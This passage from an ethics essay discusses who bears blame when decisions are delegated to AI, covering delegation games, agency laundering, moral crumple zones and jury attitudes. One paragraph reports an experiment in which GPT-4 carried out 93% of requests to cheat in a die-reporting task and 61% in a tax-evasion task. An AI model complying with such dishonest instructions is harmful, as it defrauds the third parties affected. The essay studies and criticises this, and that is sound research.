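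A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment for choosing the unfair division. If A delegated and B chose it, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. A earned 5.93 points by delegating, compared with 4.80 by dividing fairly and 4.73 by dividing unfairly. When nobody could punish, 17% of the A players delegated, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time and the punishers did not become stricter.

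Nobody can take anything away from a refund system, as they could from B, so a closer comparison is the version in which A could delegate only to a computerised die with a 40% chance of an unfair result. A lost 2.98 points when the die came out unfair, against 4.64 for choosing the unfair division directly. Delegating to the die reduced A's punishment by a little over a third, compared with more than two thirds for delegating to B. The reduction for a learning system may be between the two, since people blame an AI more readily than a die.

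Bartling and Fischbacher predicted punishment with a simple measure: a player's share of the increase in the probability of the unfair result. Take a version in which A could only divide fairly or delegate. Outsiders guessed that 62% of A players would delegate and 39% of B players would then be unfair, so the initial probability was 0.62 × 0.39, or about 0.24. Delegating raises it to 0.39, and B's unfair choice raises it to 1. A's share is therefore

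(0.39 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.20,

and B's is 0.80. Chance gets no share. This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, more than the inequality of the result (21%) or the unkindness of each player's action (29%).

The measure would give odd results as a moral standard. The retailer would bear no responsibility for a typical wrong refund decision, because replacing the clerks with System A cut the chance of one from 3% to 1%. But it would bear full responsibility for the refusal of the widow's gift claim, because System A refuses every gift claim.

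### Rules, examples and goals

People may also delegate to avoid thinking badly of themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants watch ten rolls of a die on a screen and report the results, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The others had to instruct a machine to report for them:

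- *Rules.* Participants wrote down what the machine should report for each of the six numbers, so a cheat had to specify, for example, that it should report a two as a six. About 75% were honest.
- *Examples.* Participants trained the machine on one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. About 50% chose the honest set.
- *Goals.* Participants turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 15% chose full accuracy.

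This study had 597 participants. A second study, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures. The 15% figure is partly due to a strict definition of cheating, which included setting the dial even one notch away from full accuracy. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people ask for a lie without spelling it out. This is plausible, although the participants' reports of their feelings showed no clear pattern. Participants who gave vague instructions could still have endorsed the cheating. When a separate group was asked what each set of examples would teach the machine, they mostly answered correctly. Someone who trained it on all sixes for the money therefore endorsed the false reports as a class, much like the manager who chose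 a refund system to cheat customers.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, about a quarter of participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for some cheating, whether they were writing to a person or to a machine. Human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But a retailer that replaces its clerks with an automated system loses people who might have refused to cheat a customer.

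Delegation sometimes makes people behave better rather than worse. As its title indicates, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

### Agency laundering

The dial suggests that a deployer could deliberately give vague instructions, so that there is nothing specific to endorse, and thereby exploit the argument that deployers do not endorse everything their systems do.

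Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a head of department who wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of the people who teach it. The head hands the decision to a committee, having picked members who also want to abolish it, and later tells the teachers that the committee decided. Someone launders their agency in this way if:

1. they are morally responsible for some area of activity;
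2. they give another person, group or process a causal role in it;
3. they present what it does as, for example, neutral or reliable;
4. this obscures how far they caused the results themselves; and
5. they therefore fail to account properly for what happened.

Another head might expect the same result but set up the committee because they believe decisions should be made democratically. That is not laundering, because this head only needs to explain the decision to delegate, which nobody has hidden.

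The Houston school district, for example, dismissed teachers based on scores from a computer program, which it defended as a reliable measure of students' progress. But statisticians had warned that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on the test results the program used. So the district told teachers they were ineffective using scores that could not show this. Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that the district laundered its agency.

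Suppose a refund manager wants to cut payments. She could write a rule against gift claims, but then she would have to defend it. Instead she tells the system to reduce payments by 10%, avoids finding out how it does so, and assures customers that the system assesses every claim neutrally. The system starts refusing gift claims. When the widow complains, the manager says she never approved of such a rule.

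The manager's denial may be true. If she expected the savings to come from valid claims and still wanted them, she endorsed wrongful refusals, and her denial is misleading. If she had no idea where the savings would come from, she endorsed only the savings. But she has no opinion of the gift rule only because she arranged not to have one. That does not lessen her responsibility for the refusals, which resulted from a target she set knowing that the money had to come from somewhere. She also wronged the widow, who is entitled to ask for her reasons, by hiding the decision that needs explaining.

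The additional wrong depends on the concealment. A manager who set the same target and told customers that nobody knew how the system would meet it would be reckless, but she would not commit this additional wrong.

Vague instructions can also be innocent, since nobody can foresee every claim. A manager who tells the system to settle claims quickly and fairly, and then reads a sample of refusals every week, has a good reason to leave the details open. One way to tell the two managers apart is to ask whether each would have given the same instruction if she had to sign every rule the system derived from it. Many people in the die experiments would probably have failed that test, because about 85% set dishonest goals but only about 25% wrote dishonest rules.

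Rubel, Castro and Pham suggest that a toy maker launders its agency if it says that its learning toy was too opaque for anyone to predict that it would hurt a child. That criticism seems too strong if the statement is true and the company also explains why it sold such a toy, but it is fair if the toy's opacity is the company's whole answer.

### The nearest human

Laundering moves attention from a person with power to a machine, but people can also blame someone with very little power for what a machine did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people hold someone responsible for an automated system's behaviour although that person had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according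 to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

The reviewer with 58 seconds for each refund claim is in this position. If the widow complains, the manager can truthfully say that a staff member approved the refusal. The reviewer and the manager might both say they never really endorsed the refusal, but the reviewer has the better excuse, because she did not choose the conditions that kept her from understanding the decision.

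People may not make enough allowance for how much control someone had when they assign blame. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments, with 780 participants in total, about a hospital AI that wrongly gives a patient low priority, after which the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise each decision or only step in when necessary, although these roles give her quite different amounts of control. The second experiment varied whether the system followed the reasons its users cared about and whether anybody properly understood it. These factors clearly affected how participants judged the IT staff and the board, but not how they judged the nurse. This suggests that exposing a bad design leads people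 to blame more of those involved, but not to blame the person closest to the harm any less.

### Whether the blame is deserved

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible even when an AI chooses the means. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that in some cases it would be unjust to blame anyone, and they could accept that people do it anyway. If nobody deserves blame for a harm, the people who blame the developer are mistaken, even if there are many of them.

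There are good reasons not to treat these judgements as a guide to what people deserve. People blamed Henry less when the story described the AI as two components, although this didn't change what he did. Players in role A who delegated lost 1.31 points if B was unfair and 0.24 if B was fair, although they had made the same choice. Some jurors assigned more fault to the victim after learning only that an AI is not a legal person.

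Other patterns are easier to defend. It is reasonable to blame someone who orders a crime more than someone who carelessly names a goal, because only the first person intends the crime. That justification rests on the difference between intending a harm and risking one, so it would hold even if the participants had answered differently.

Their answers still matter in practice, because ordinary people sit on juries. Nguyen and colleagues propose that when an AI company and a user have both been careless, the victim should be able to collect all the compensation she is due from either one. This would protect her if jurors shifted the AI's fault to a user who could not pay. It would not help if they shifted the fault only to her, as happened in 23 of the answers, because that would already have reduced the compensation she was due.
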